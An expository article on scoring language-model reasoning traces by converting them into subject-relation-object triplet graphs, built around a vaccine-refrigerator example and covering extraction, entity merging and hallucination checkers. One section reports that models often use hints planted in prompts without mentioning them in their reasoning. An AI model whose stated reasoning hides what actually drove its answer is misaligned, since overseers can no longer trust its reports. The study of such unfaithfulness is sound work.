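# Knowledge graphs of subject-relation-object triplets as a test of AI reasoning

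## Reasoning traces, triplets and the argument from graph to conclusion

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each written as a triplet of subject, relation and object. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes (Paris, capital of, France). Knowledge graphs began as a way to store and look up facts, but researchers now also use them to study how language models reason. They take the text that a model writes on the way to an answer, break it into triplets, join these into a graph, and score the graph. They do this mainly because a program can count the missing links in a graph much more easily than it can judge a page of prose. Whether a good score is evidence of good reasoning depends on several assumptions that are easy to overlook.

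### Reasoning traces and correct answers

A language model usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers a hard question. These steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the trace from the query before it (the question and any documents supplied with it) and from the answer after it.

Suppose that a clinic asks a model whether batch 7 of a vaccine is still usable, and supplies the overnight equipment log and the vaccine's leaflet. The model writes:

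> The power failed at 02:00, so the refrigerator stopped. It warmed to 14 °C. The vaccine spoils above 8 °C. So batch 7 has spoiled.

The first three sentences matter even when the last one is correct, because a model can reach a correct answer with little or no real reasoning. Batch 7 has either spoiled or not, so a coin toss will get it right half the time. A model can also answer from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives the example of an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has met the definition can answer by recalling it.

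A model can also reach the right answer from memory after its reasoning trace has gone wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines mathematical solutions that jump to the correct answer after a disconnected chain of reasoning. For 83% of these solutions, the correct answer was among the model's most probable answers when the researchers made it answer with no working. Some of those answers were easy to guess, but guessing did not account for the whole figure, and the researchers concluded that memorisation contributed significantly. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that look up facts before answering. When the search misses the evidence, a capable model can fill the gap from memory, and the answer then gives no sign that the search failed. In the deliberately difficult test set of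 *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still reached the right answer.

Nwadike and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot bypass the trace and inspect the computation inside many leading models, because the developers do not release the models' internals. There is also some reason to expect, though no guarantee, that the trace affects the answer. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, but it can take more steps on a harder problem by writing down partial results and using them in later steps.

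### Triplets, graphs and entailment

A *triplet* is a statement in three parts, (subject, relation, object). The second sentence of the refrigerator example gives (refrigerator, warmed to, 14 °C). Some papers call a triplet a "triple", or call its parts head, relation and tail.

A *triplet graph* is a set of triplets drawn as a diagram. Subjects and objects are the nodes, and each relation is a labelled arrow from its subject to its object. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, gives the reference definition in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026). Under that definition a term that occurs in several triplets is a single node. Take (power failure, stopped, refrigerator) and (refrigerator, warmed to, 14 °C). The two triplets share the node "refrigerator", and nothing else joins them. (Other researchers use whole reasoning steps as nodes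 and draw arrows for the dependencies between them, as in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026).)

A *path* is a chain of triplets in which each one starts at the node where the previous one ended, a definition that *ProgRAG* (2025) states formally as

(e₀, r₁, e₁) → (e₁, r₂, e₂) → … → (e_{d−1}, r_d, e_d),

where the e's are entities, the r's are relations and d is the number of triplets. The two triplets above form a path of length two from "power failure" to "14 °C".

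A node is *reachable* from another if such a path leads to it. "14 °C" is reachable from "power failure", but not the reverse, because the arrows run in only one direction.

A *component* is a set of nodes that can all be reached from one another, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Adding (vaccine, spoils above, 8 °C) to the two triplets above gives the graph a second component, because the new triplet shares no node with them. A fourth triplet, (refrigerator, contained, vaccine), would join the two components, but nothing in the model's trace places the vaccine, or batch 7, in the refrigerator, although nearly every reader will assume it.

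*Entailment* is a relation between claims that a graph need not show with an arrow. W3C defines one graph as entailing another if the second is true in every possible arrangement of the world in which the first is true. "The refrigerator warmed to 14 °C" entails "the refrigerator warmed to more than 8 °C", but not that anything inside has spoiled.

Researchers in language processing often use a looser relation. The standard definition in that field, which NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeats, requires only that a human who reads the first text would typically infer that the second is most likely true. In the batch 7 example, a typical reader of the first three sentences who knows what the clinic asked would infer that the batch has probably spoiled, so the looser relation plausibly holds. The strict relation does not hold, because batch 7 might have spent the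 night in a delivery van. A claim that the conclusion *follows* from the premises requires either the strict relation or an explicit statement of the assumptions that fill the gap.

The three-part form is much older than language models. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, dates the first public draft of RDF, W3C's triplet format, to 1997 and the first official Recommendation to 1999. Whoever publishes RDF data has already decided what the subject, relation and object are, but in ordinary prose these still have to be identified. *Open Information Extraction from the Web* (Banko, Cafarella and colleagues, 2007) introduced TextRunner, a program that made a single pass over nine million web pages and extracted relations that nobody had named in advance. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues note that older extraction methods of this kind behave consistently but break down when the wording varies.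 Language models have largely replaced them for varied, open-ended text because they cope better with paraphrase and with relations that a text leaves implicit. However, language models sometimes invent triplets and may produce different ones on a second run. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *REFCHECKER*, first used GPT-4 and Claude 2 as extractors and later trained a smaller open model to do the same job.

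### Four meanings of reasoning quality

People who call a trace "good reasoning" may be referring to any of four properties, and a trace can have one without the other three.

They may mean that its claims are true, that is, that the refrigerator did warm to 14 °C and the vaccine does spoil above 8 °C.

They may mean that its claims are supported by the given evidence. A supported claim can still be false, as the claim about the temperature would be if the thermometer was broken and recorded 14 °C while the air stayed at 5 °C. A claim can also be true but unsupported. This would happen if the model correctly added that the refrigerator is ten years old when neither document mentions its age.

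They may mean that the steps follow from one another. Lee and Hockenmaier call this validity and find two standards for it in the literature. The stricter standard requires the earlier steps to entail the new one, while the weaker requires only that they not contradict it. In the refrigerator example, "Batch 7 was made in Belgium" would meet only the weaker standard, since nothing there implies or contradicts it. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from coherence, which is whether the earlier steps have supplied what a step depends on. If the sentences of a sound argument are shuffled, every claim may still be deducible from the evidence, but some will appear before their reasons. The refrigerator example has a small fault of this kind even in its original order, since batch 7 first appears in the sentence where it is described as spoiled.

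Finally, they may mean that the trace is faithful, which is to say that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful trace as one where the information that settles the answer passes from the prompt through the trace to the answer, whereas with an unfaithful trace it goes directly from the prompt to the answer. If the clinic's log had the file name "batch7_discard", for example, the model might take its answer from the file name and write the four sentences anyway. Even if all four were true and the documents supported them, the trace would be a poor guide to why the model answered as it did.

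*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models frequently used the hint to answer without mentioning it in their reasoning trace. The review also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to succeed. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter, say from 14 °C to 4 °C, and checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, the trace is weak evidence of how the model computed the answer. If it does, the reasoning may still be incorrect, because a model can depend on written steps that are wrong.

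Papers do not use consistent terms for these meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier report that "faithfulness" most commonly means logical consistency with the query and the previous steps, and that only some papers use it for a match with the model's internal process. Pham and colleagues call a step "faithful" if the supplied documents support it or if it is a valid deduction from them, and they use "process faithfulness" for the match with the computation. The scoring rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a single item, "factuality", for claims that are both correct and grounded in the problem. It is unclear how to score the broken thermometer example under that item, because the claim that the refrigerator warmed to 14 °C is grounded but false.

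### From the graph to the conclusion

The works cited here do not fully set out the argument from a well-ordered graph to the judgment that the conclusion follows. The version below is a reconstruction based on what they measure and how they interpret the results.

1. The triplets have the same content as the text.
2. Each triplet is supported.
3. The triplets link the evidence to the conclusion.
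4. Each step has its prerequisites.
5. Links of this kind make the conclusion follow.

Therefore, the conclusion follows.

This argument does not address faithfulness. Even if all five premises are true, the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, come close to stating several of the premises. They train a medical language model using triplet graphs and say that converting text to triplets produces "a structured representation of its underlying logic", which is a rather strong version of premise 1. One of their scores measures how much of a reference graph, a graph taken as correct, the model's reasoning reproduces in a single connected piece. They interpret a high score as a sign that the model has built a "logically consistent narrative from evidence to conclusion". The score measures connection (premise 3), and they do not argue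 separately at that point for the step from connection to logical consistency (premise 5).

Other work relies on parts of the argument. Hu and colleagues check each triplet against a reference text and label it as entailed, contradicted or neither, which tests premise 2. They call it a "key assumption" of their method that splitting a text into triplets makes the evaluation finer and more accurate. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) rewards a model in training for reasoning graphs with fewer separate components, and also rewards reachability. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a convention that corresponds to premise 4, for problems whose solution is a graph of entities. Each step is an arrow between two entities, and coherence is the correct order of the arrows. They warn that the convention may not carry over to problems without a straightforward graph form, such as commonsense reasoning.

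Premise 2 should cover only the triplets that serve as reasons. If "each triplet" includes the conclusion, then the evidence already bears out the claim that batch 7 has spoiled, and the links are unnecessary.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, and a small change to the example shows why that premise needs its own defence. If we repair the gap in the model's trace by adding (refrigerator, contained, batch 7) and (batch 7, is a batch of, vaccine), and write the conclusion as (batch 7, has become, spoiled), the whole graph becomes one component, with a path from "power failure" through "refrigerator" and "batch 7" to "spoiled". If the leaflet instead gave the limit as 20 °C, and the model copied this correctly but still concluded that the batch had spoiled, only one label would change. The graph would still be a single component with the same shape and the same path, which passes through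 neither temperature. But the conclusion would no longer follow, because 14 is less than 20.

A defender of the method might reasonably reply that premise 4 rules this case out, because a temperature above the limit is a prerequisite for spoiling. But to check that prerequisite, someone has to compare two numbers, and counting nodes, arrows or components doesn't do that. The following sections test the five premises, including how far premise 1 holds when a program does the extraction.

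## How a reasoning trace is turned into a graph

Premise 1 is that the triplets have the same content as the text. This depends on how the text is converted, which takes six steps: splitting the text, resolving pronouns, extracting triplets, merging entities, normalising relations and assembling the graph. Some systems combine several steps in one request to a language model. Each step still involves a choice, and a different choice can change the graph, and therefore the score, for the same trace.

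For the refrigerator example, a sensible conversion yields four triplets:

- T1 (power failure, stopped, refrigerator)
- T2 (refrigerator, warmed to, 14 °C)
- T3 (vaccine, spoils above, 8 °C)
- T4 (batch 7, has state, spoiled)

The argument also relies on two facts that the model never wrote down:

- T5 (batch 7, is a batch of, vaccine)
- T6 (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator)

### From sentences to triplets

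Splitting divides the whole trace into a list of short pieces. The four-sentence refrigerator example hardly needs it, but real traces can be very long. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, the models could write up to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per trace. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues divide a document into sections, then paragraphs, then sentences, and extract triplets from one sentence at a time so that they can trace each triplet back to its sentence. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead splits at the phrases that most often open a step. If "So" were the only such phrase, the refrigerator example would be split into two pieces, one with the three sentences of evidence and one with the conclusion.

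Splitting the text into small pieces makes each triplet easy to trace to its source, but it separates pronouns from the words they refer to. For example, an extractor given only "It warmed to 14 °C" can't tell that the sentence involves a refrigerator.

*Coreference resolution* deals with this by replacing each pronoun or variant name with one standard name, so "It" becomes "The refrigerator". If a designer skips this step, T2 becomes (It, warmed to, 14 °C), and the graph of T1 to T4 has eight nodes instead of seven and four components instead of three. Adding T5 and T6 would join the other nodes into one component but leave "It" and "14 °C" in a separate component. The most important piece of evidence would then have no link to the conclusion, even though any human reader would have understood the original sentence.

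Unresolved pronouns can make a trace look less connected than it is, but in a longer text they can also make it look more connected, because every "it" becomes the same node. Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *KGGen*, found this in graphs from OpenIE, an older extractor that works from the grammar of each sentence. Nodes such as "it" and "are" carried no useful information but were often among the best-connected.

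Meher and Domeniconi (2025), in *Inside CORE-KG*, measured how much coreference resolution contributes by switching it off. Their texts were court opinions about human smuggling, where the same man may appear as "Defendant Lewis", "driver Lewis" and "Lewis". In their system, a language model goes through the text once for each kind of entity, starting with people and then places, and standardises the names. Without this step, node duplication rose by 28.25%. *CORE-KG* (2025), which introduced the system, defines the duplication rate as redundant nodes divided by all nodes. If n nodes stand for the same thing, n − 1 of them count as redundant. The unresolved refrigerator graph has one redundant node out of eight, a rate of 12.5%.

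Coreference resolution did not always help. In one of Meher and Domeniconi's cases, it cut the rate from 22.92% to 11.9%, but in another it raised the rate from 4.55% to 14.71%. The mixed result is perhaps unsurprising, since resolving a pronoun requires a judgement about meaning. In the refrigerator example, grammar alone would allow "It" to refer to the power.

The extraction step then turns the resolved sentences into triplets. The designer has to decide how far a triplet may depart from the wording. T2 is nearly a copy of its sentence, but T1 is not, because "the refrigerator stopped" has a subject and a verb but no object. To produce T1, an extractor has to turn "the power failed" into a noun and read "so" as a statement of cause. It also has to drop 02:00 or put it in another triplet, such as (power failure, occurred at, 02:00).

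Designers usually write rules for such cases. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues keep negations and words like "may" inside the relation. Without that rule, "batch 7 may have spoiled" and "batch 7 has spoiled" could both become T4. Mu and colleagues prefer to split descriptions into separate triplets, so "hard mass in upper outer quadrant of left breast" becomes a breast mass with a texture and a location. Mo and colleagues have the model list the entities first, then find the relations in a separate request. They found that this made the entities more consistent.

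The designer must also decide whether the extractor should include T5 and T6. Without them, the graph represents what the model wrote, including the gap, while adding them gives the argument a charitable reader would reconstruct. Some prompts explicitly ask for missing links, as the section on extraction errors discusses below.

### From triplets to a graph

Entity merging gives each entity in the list of triplets a single name. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues use the question of whether the director of *Inception* also directed *Interstellar* to show what happens when merging fails. The graph contains both films and their director, but one film links to "Christopher Nolan" and the other to "Chris Nolan", so no path connects the films even though extraction found both facts.

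A program therefore needs a rule for when two names are similar enough to merge. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, compare names by their letters. They cut each word into overlapping runs of three letters. For two single words in which no run repeats, the similarity is

s = 1 − (runs found in only one of the words) / (total runs in both words).

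The full score, which also handles names of several words, is then 2s/(1 + s), and the method merges two names if their score is above 0.85. "Refrigerator" and "refrigerators" have 21 three-letter runs in total, and only "ors" is unshared, so s = 20/21 and the score is 0.98, high enough to merge them. "Refrigerator" and "fridge" have 14 runs in total and share only "fri", which appears once in each name, so s = 2/14 = 1/7. Their score is 0.25, so the method keeps them separate even though they are synonyms.

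Sternfeld and colleagues were mapping trends in technology, and some of their other rules suit that purpose better than testing reasoning. For example, they delete every word of fewer than three characters before comparing names. In the refrigerator example, this would delete both temperatures and shorten "batch 7" to "batch", the same name "batch 8" would get.

The main alternative is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge. Comparing embeddings can in principle match "fridge" with "refrigerator", though Sternfeld and colleagues found embeddings inaccurate for specialised terms. Mo and colleagues avoid a numerical threshold by having a language model propose groups of equivalent names, then using a further request to check each group.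 They give "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" as names that belong together, and acknowledge that their method still merges too much in some places and too little in others.

Merging too much may be the worse error for judging reasoning, because it can create a link that the trace never made. Suppose a program decides that "batch 7" and "vaccine" are the same thing. T4 becomes (vaccine, has state, spoiled), which is a much bigger claim, and T3 and T4 now share a node without any need for T5. Mu and colleagues' prompt runs a similar risk. It has the extractor replace expressions like "the patient's mass" with the most precise name in the text, and offers "invasive ductal carcinoma" as an example. But whether the mass is a carcinoma is exactly what a diagnosis has to establish. (The sample output in the same prompt keeps the two apart, with a biopsy between them.)

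Relations also need to be normalised, so that phrases such as "has state", "has become" and "is now" all get the same label. An extractor with an *open* vocabulary can use any phrase it finds in the text, while one with a *fixed* vocabulary must choose from a list. The list often comes from an *ontology*, which specifies the permitted relations and the types of thing each may connect.

A fixed vocabulary for cold storage might contain "has temperature" and "has maximum temperature". T2 would become (refrigerator, has temperature, 14 °C) and T3 (vaccine, has maximum temperature, 8 °C), and a program could then compare the two numbers. But T1 could not be expressed unless the vocabulary also included a relation for breakdowns. Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, where some sentences about space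 expressed relations that were missing from the ontology. The benchmark counted the resulting triplets as hallucinations even though the text supported them. An open vocabulary avoids this problem, but Mo and colleagues observe that it often produces relations so specific that each occurs only once.

Normalisation also sets the direction of each arrow. T6 runs from batch 7 to the refrigerator. The previous section filled the same gap with (refrigerator, contained, batch 7), which states the same fact but runs the other way. Only that version gives a path from "power failure" to "spoiled", because the path has to go from the refrigerator to the batch. Anyone measuring reachability therefore has to set the direction of every relation in advance, or the result will depend on whether the model wrote "contained" or "was stored in".

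Assembly, the simplest step, draws the cleaned triplets as a graph. T1 to T4 form seven nodes in three components: the refrigerator with its power failure and its temperature, the vaccine with its limit, and batch 7 with its state. T5 and T6 add no nodes but join the three components into one.

The graph itself does not record the order of the sentences, so shuffling the trace would produce the same graph as long as the pronouns were resolved correctly. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues store the position of the source sentence with each triplet. Without this or similar information, a reader could not use the graph to check whether the reasons came before the conclusion.

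### Parsers and language models as extractors

The procedure described so far is *free extraction*, in which a program produces whatever triplets it finds in the text. The program can be a grammar-based parser or a language model.

Sternfeld and colleagues compared a parser with language models on 15-line passages from a survey article about language models. The parser, from spaCy, a software library for analysing sentences, extracted an average of 3.9 triplets per passage, while human annotators found 8.1 and the language models found up to 17.0. The researchers say the language model they chose takes ten times as long to run as spaCy, but the times they list, 0.104 and 0.013 seconds per line, give a ratio of eight.

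The figure of 17.0 came from a version of Mistral, a small open model, that the researchers had trained further on their own examples. A quarter of its output was in the wrong format, and 50.4% of its triplets failed a check that the subject and object appear in the passage. The researchers chose Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and put a few worked examples in the prompt. It produced 15.3 triplets per passage, all in the right format, and 7.9% failed the check. The human annotators' triplets failed at almost the same rate, 7.2%, because the annotators had changed the endings of some words.

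spaCy's low count is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, in the pipeline as described, spaCy received only the sentences that another program had already picked out as claims, whereas the language models received the whole passage. Second, the check for invented content tests only whether the words occur in the text. The triplet (refrigerator, warmed to, 8 °C) would pass even if it were wrong, because both "refrigerator" and "8 °C" occur in the trace. The comparison therefore shows that language models extract more triplets, but not how many of the extra ones are right.

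Mo and colleagues tested whether the content of a text is preserved when it is converted to a graph, which is closer to premise 1. They took 100 articles, listed 15 facts from each, and had a language model judge whether each fact could be inferred from the relevant part of the graph. Their own extractor, which uses a language model and merges similar entities, preserved 66.07% of the facts. GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that also uses a language model, preserved 47.80%, and the grammar-based OpenIE preserved 29.84%. Some of the losses may have come from the search for the relevant part of the graph, since the judge saw only that part. Still, on this evidence language models extract facts from varied prose much better than the grammar-based system does, though even the best of the three systems lost about a third of the facts.

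### Agreement between extractors as a filter

One way to remove bad triplets is to run several extractors and keep only the triplets they agree on. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *MedPRMBench* to build a test set for programs that check medical reasoning. They have three language models extract triplets independently from the same text, and they keep a triplet if at least two models produced it. Two triplets count as the same if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 for both the subjects and the objects, and at least 0.6 for the relations.

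In the worked example, about a dislocated shoulder, the models proposed 36 triplets in total and 10 survived. The pool could contain several wordings of one fact, so the other 26 were not necessarily wrong. The pipeline then added a link between two nodes with similar names, so one of the 11 arrows in the finished graph did not come from the models' triplets.

A low similarity threshold can also hide errors. If the embeddings of "warmed to" and "cooled to" were close enough to pass it, a model that misread the log would count as agreeing with one that read it correctly.

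Requiring agreement also does little to catch errors that the extractors share. Language models may well fill that gap with T6, just as readers do, and T6 passes if two of the three extractors supply it. Tiwari and colleagues recognise that different prompts can produce the same plausible triplet even when it is absent from the text, so they also require the subject and object to match words in the source. T6 would pass that test too, because "batch 7" and "refrigerator" both appear in the trace.

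Mu and colleagues require two of three models to agree when they build their reference graphs, but use a single model to extract triplets from each trace they score. A low score may therefore reflect an error in the extraction.

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose measuring agreement instead of filtering by it. They run the same extractor k times on the same text and compare every pair of runs. For the sets of triplets E⁽ⁱ⁾ from each run i, the consistency is

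EC = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} |E⁽ⁱ⁾ ∩ E⁽ʲ⁾| / |E⁽ⁱ⁾ ∪ E⁽ʲ⁾|,

that is, the average share of triplets that two runs have in common. Suppose one run returns T1 to T4, and another returns the same except that T2 reads (refrigerator, reached, 14 °C). The runs share three triplets out of five distinct ones, so the consistency is 0.6, although nothing of substance has changed. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues suggest a variant that gives credit for similar wording. Neither version measures accuracy, because an extractor that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.

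Tiwari and colleagues provide figures on how much filtering helps. They used Text2KGBench, a benchmark of sentences with known correct triplets and fixed relation vocabularies, which has one part based on DBpedia and another based on Wikidata (two large public knowledge graphs). They generated triplets with three different prompts, and accepted a triplet if it met any one of three conditions:

- at least two prompts produced it, and its subject and object closely match the text;
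- the model quoted a passage that supports it, and the passage scores well on a check of its wording;
- its subject and object roughly match the text.

The table compares the pool of triplets from all three prompts before and after filtering. F1 combines the share of extracted triplets that are correct with the share of correct triplets that the system found. The hallucination rates measure how often the text does not support a subject or object, and how often a relation is outside the fixed vocabulary.

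| Measure | DBpedia, unfiltered | DBpedia, filtered | Wikidata, unfiltered | Wikidata, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Relation hallucination | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Object hallucination | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Subject hallucination | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The filters improved F1 slightly and reduced invented relations and objects, but unsupported subjects became more common. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the increase to the most permissive condition, which lets through triplets whose subjects only roughly match the text.

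The gain looks even smaller next to the other results. Pooling two of the three prompts without any filter gave an F1 of 0.68 on the DBpedia part. Adding the third prompt lowered this to 0.64, and the filters raised it to 0.69. Much of the filters' effect was therefore to remove noise that one prompt had introduced. The results also don't show how much agreement contributes, because a triplet could pass without it. The benchmark consists of short, independent sentences, so it doesn't test the pronouns and distant references that make a reasoning trace difficult.

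### Matching to a reference graph and structured writing

Free extraction can go wrong at any of the six steps, and there are two ways to avoid some of them.

One approach starts from a reference graph and looks for the triplet that best matches each sentence of the trace. Researchers have done this with Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, as the section on prerequisites describes. Mu and colleagues combine the two approaches by extracting triplets freely and then matching their parts to a reference graph by embedding similarity.

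Matching requires much less merging and normalising, because the entities and relations already have standard names. But it can capture only what the makers of the reference graph included. If the reference graph for the clinic contains T3 but nothing about power failures, the first sentence of the trace has no counterpart, and a program must either ignore it or force a bad match. Matching can also hide errors. If the model had written that the vaccine spoils above 20 °C, the closest triplet might still be T3, which has the correct limit of 8 °C. A program with a loose matching threshold would then credit the model with a fact it got wrong.

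The other way is to have the model write its reasoning in structured form from the start, which removes the need for a separate extractor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chains to Graphs*, trained a model to do this. They had GPT-4o produce several reasoning graphs for each logic question, merged them into one graph per question, and kept that graph if it led to the correct answer. They then trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 10,000 of these graphs. The trained model writes a list of links between reasoning steps before it answers. The nodes are whole steps, so the result is a statement graph, and getting triplets would still require extraction.

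The training also raised the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 43.29% to 61.03%. The gains ranged from 38 percentage points on one set of logic puzzles to less than half a point on a set of law-school admission questions. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the change came from the format and how much came from training on a stronger model's solutions. Either way, the graphs describe the reasoning of a model that performs differently from the original, so they are weak evidence about the traces the original would have written.

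A structured format could change what a model writes even without training. Having to fill in a subject, a relation and an object for every claim might lead the model to add T6, the missing triplet that places batch 7 in the refrigerator. The graph would then have one fewer gap, but it would no longer be a graph of the four sentences the clinic received.

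## Support: whether the evidence bears out each triplet

Premise 2 is that each triplet is supported. To test it, a program compares each triplet separately with the evidence, which in the refrigerator example is the equipment log and the leaflet. Most of the methods come from research on *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to state things that are false or that their sources do not contain. They were designed mostly for summaries and factual claims rather than reasoning traces, which limits the errors they can catch.

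### Three verdicts

Each triplet receives one of three verdicts. It is *entailed* if a reader can infer it directly from the evidence, *contradicted* if it conflicts with the evidence, and *neutral* if the evidence does not show whether it is true. Suppose the log records that the refrigerator warmed to 14 °C overnight. Then (refrigerator, warmed to, 14 °C) is entailed, (refrigerator, stayed at, 5 °C) is contradicted, and (refrigerator, has age, ten years) is neutral.

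Two kinds of program reach these verdicts. The first is an *entailment model*, a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts with known verdicts. It reads the evidence and the triplet and gives each possible verdict a probability, and researchers take the most probable one. Some versions give only the probability that the triplet is inconsistent with the evidence. Many entailment models can read only short passages, so researchers split long evidence into pieces and combine the results.

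A *language-model judge* is a general model such as GPT-4. The researcher prompts it with the evidence and the triplet and asks for a verdict in words. A judge can read much longer evidence, but it costs more to run, and its general knowledge can interfere with the verdict.

### RefChecker and GraphEval

Two systems from 2024 established the approach, and later work still builds on their designs. Their scores are mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since replaced the ones they used.

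Hu and colleagues introduced the three verdicts for triplets in their system RefChecker. They tested it on 2,100 responses from seven language models, some written from memory and some with documents supplied. Human annotators judged about 11,000 triplets. Two annotators labelled 23% of the triplets and agreed on 95% of those, so people seem to find the verdicts fairly easy to apply. The rate of contradicted triplets was 25% when the models answered from memory, 13% with noisy search results, and 6% with an accurate document.

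The programs did worse than the people. The best checker, a small classifier that uses the internal states of the open model Mistral 7B, matched the human verdict on 81% of triplets. GPT-4 matched it on 75% and Claude 2 on 52%. The best checker's macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three verdicts so that rare ones count as much as common ones, was only 61. This suggests that it was much weaker on the rarer verdicts.

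*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude 2 to turn the text into triplets and an entailment model to compare each triplet with the source. If the entailment model gives any triplet a probability above 0.5 of being inconsistent with the source, the whole text fails, and GraphEval lists the triplets responsible. It treats triplets that the source contradicts and triplets that the source neither supports nor contradicts as the same kind of failure. A later section covers a different framework from 2026 that is also called GRAPHEVAL.

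Sansford and colleagues tested three entailment models on news summaries that human annotators had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the article. They ran each model first on the whole summary and then on its triplets. Using triplets raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent texts that pass and the share of inconsistent ones that fail, so guessing scores 50.

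Failing a text for a single unsupported triplet is reasonable, but it makes longer texts more likely to fail because of the checker's mistakes. Suppose an entailment model wrongly flags 5% of supported triplets, and its mistakes are independent. A sound text with four triplets then fails 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time, and one with 40 fails 87% of the time. Reasoning traces can be far longer than news summaries, so a threshold that works for summaries could reject most sound traces.

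### Later variants

Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, extended the method to extract triplets from the source as well. His GraphEval+ finds the source triplets most similar to each triplet in the text and gives the entailment model only those, which could help because entailment models do poorly on long passages. However, its balanced accuracy on SummEval, one of the sets of news summaries, was only 53.0. Sansford and colleagues had reported 71.5 for the original GraphEval with the same kind of entailment model. Agrawal suggests the score is probably low because GraphEval+ counts every failed extraction as a hallucination. It may also be low because the entailment model has no access to source facts that the extractor misses. If the extractor skipped the log entry about 14 °C, T2 would probably fail even though the log supports it.

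Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, do without evidence altogether. They have the model answer the same question several times and check whether each triplet from the first response recurs in the others. The simplest version of their score is

H(f) = 1 − (1/|S|) · Σ_{s∈S} 𝟙[f ∈ KG_s],

where f is the triplet, S is the set of repeated responses, KG_s is the triplet graph of response s, and 𝟙 is 1 if f is in that graph and 0 otherwise. If the clinic repeated its question ten times and T2 appeared in nine of the ten graphs, its score would be 0.1. A high score indicates a probable hallucination. Two other versions use a language model to decide whether each repeated response supports the triplet, which allows for differences in wording.

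The method assumes that a model's output is consistent across repeated runs when it is accurate and varies when it is made up. Consistency may help identify true triplets, but it doesn't show whether the evidence supports them. If every run placed batch 7 in the refrigerator, T6 would get the best possible score, 0, even though neither document gives the batch's location.

Two unrelated papers from 2025 share the name *GraphCheck*. The one by Jeon and Lee (2025) deals with claims that refer to things without naming them. One example claim says that a musician in the group Tall Birds plays percussion for a band from Issaquah, Washington. Its triplets use placeholders for the unnamed musician and band: (X, is part of, Tall Birds), (X, is percussionist for, Y) and (Y, formed in, Issaquah). The system searches for documents and fills in the placeholders in up to five orders, because identifying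 the band first may make the musician easier to find. The claim passes if all its triplets pass in at least one of these orders.

The other system, *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives one verdict on the whole claim rather than a separate verdict on each triplet. It extracts one graph from the claim and one from the document. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates the representation of each node using its neighbours, then condenses each graph into a list of numbers. A language model uses these numbers and the full text to reach the verdict.

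Across seven benchmarks, this raised the average balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 from 65.3 to 71.1. GraphEval scored 65.1 on the same benchmarks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model working without graphs, scored 73.6. The gains came mainly from long documents. On news summaries whose source articles averaged 324 words, the score rose from 60.1 to 72.9, but on health claims with sources of about 77 words it fell from 76.9 to 73.6. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the graphs, because Chen and colleagues trained the graph network on fact-checking examples, while the unaided Llama had no such training.

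### Comparing whole graphs

S3KG compares entire graphs instead of individual triplets. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Context?*, use it to compare the graph of a model's response with the graph of a reference answer, and separately with the graph of the source. The score is

S = (1 − α) S_WL + α S_SBERT,

where S_WL measures similarity of structure, S_SBERT measures similarity of meaning, and α is a weight between 0 and 1, normally 0.5.

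To calculate S_WL, the program first aligns the labels of the two graphs. If the embeddings of two labels have a cosine similarity above 0.65, it treats them as the same label. It then gives each node a new label that combines the old one with the labels of its neighbours and the relations between them. After five rounds of this, a node's label reflects everything within five steps of it. The score compares how often each label occurs in the two graphs:

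S_WL = K(G₁, G₂) / √(K(G₁, G₁) · K(G₂, G₂)).

K multiplies the two graphs' counts for each label and adds up the products, and the division ensures that identical graphs score 1.

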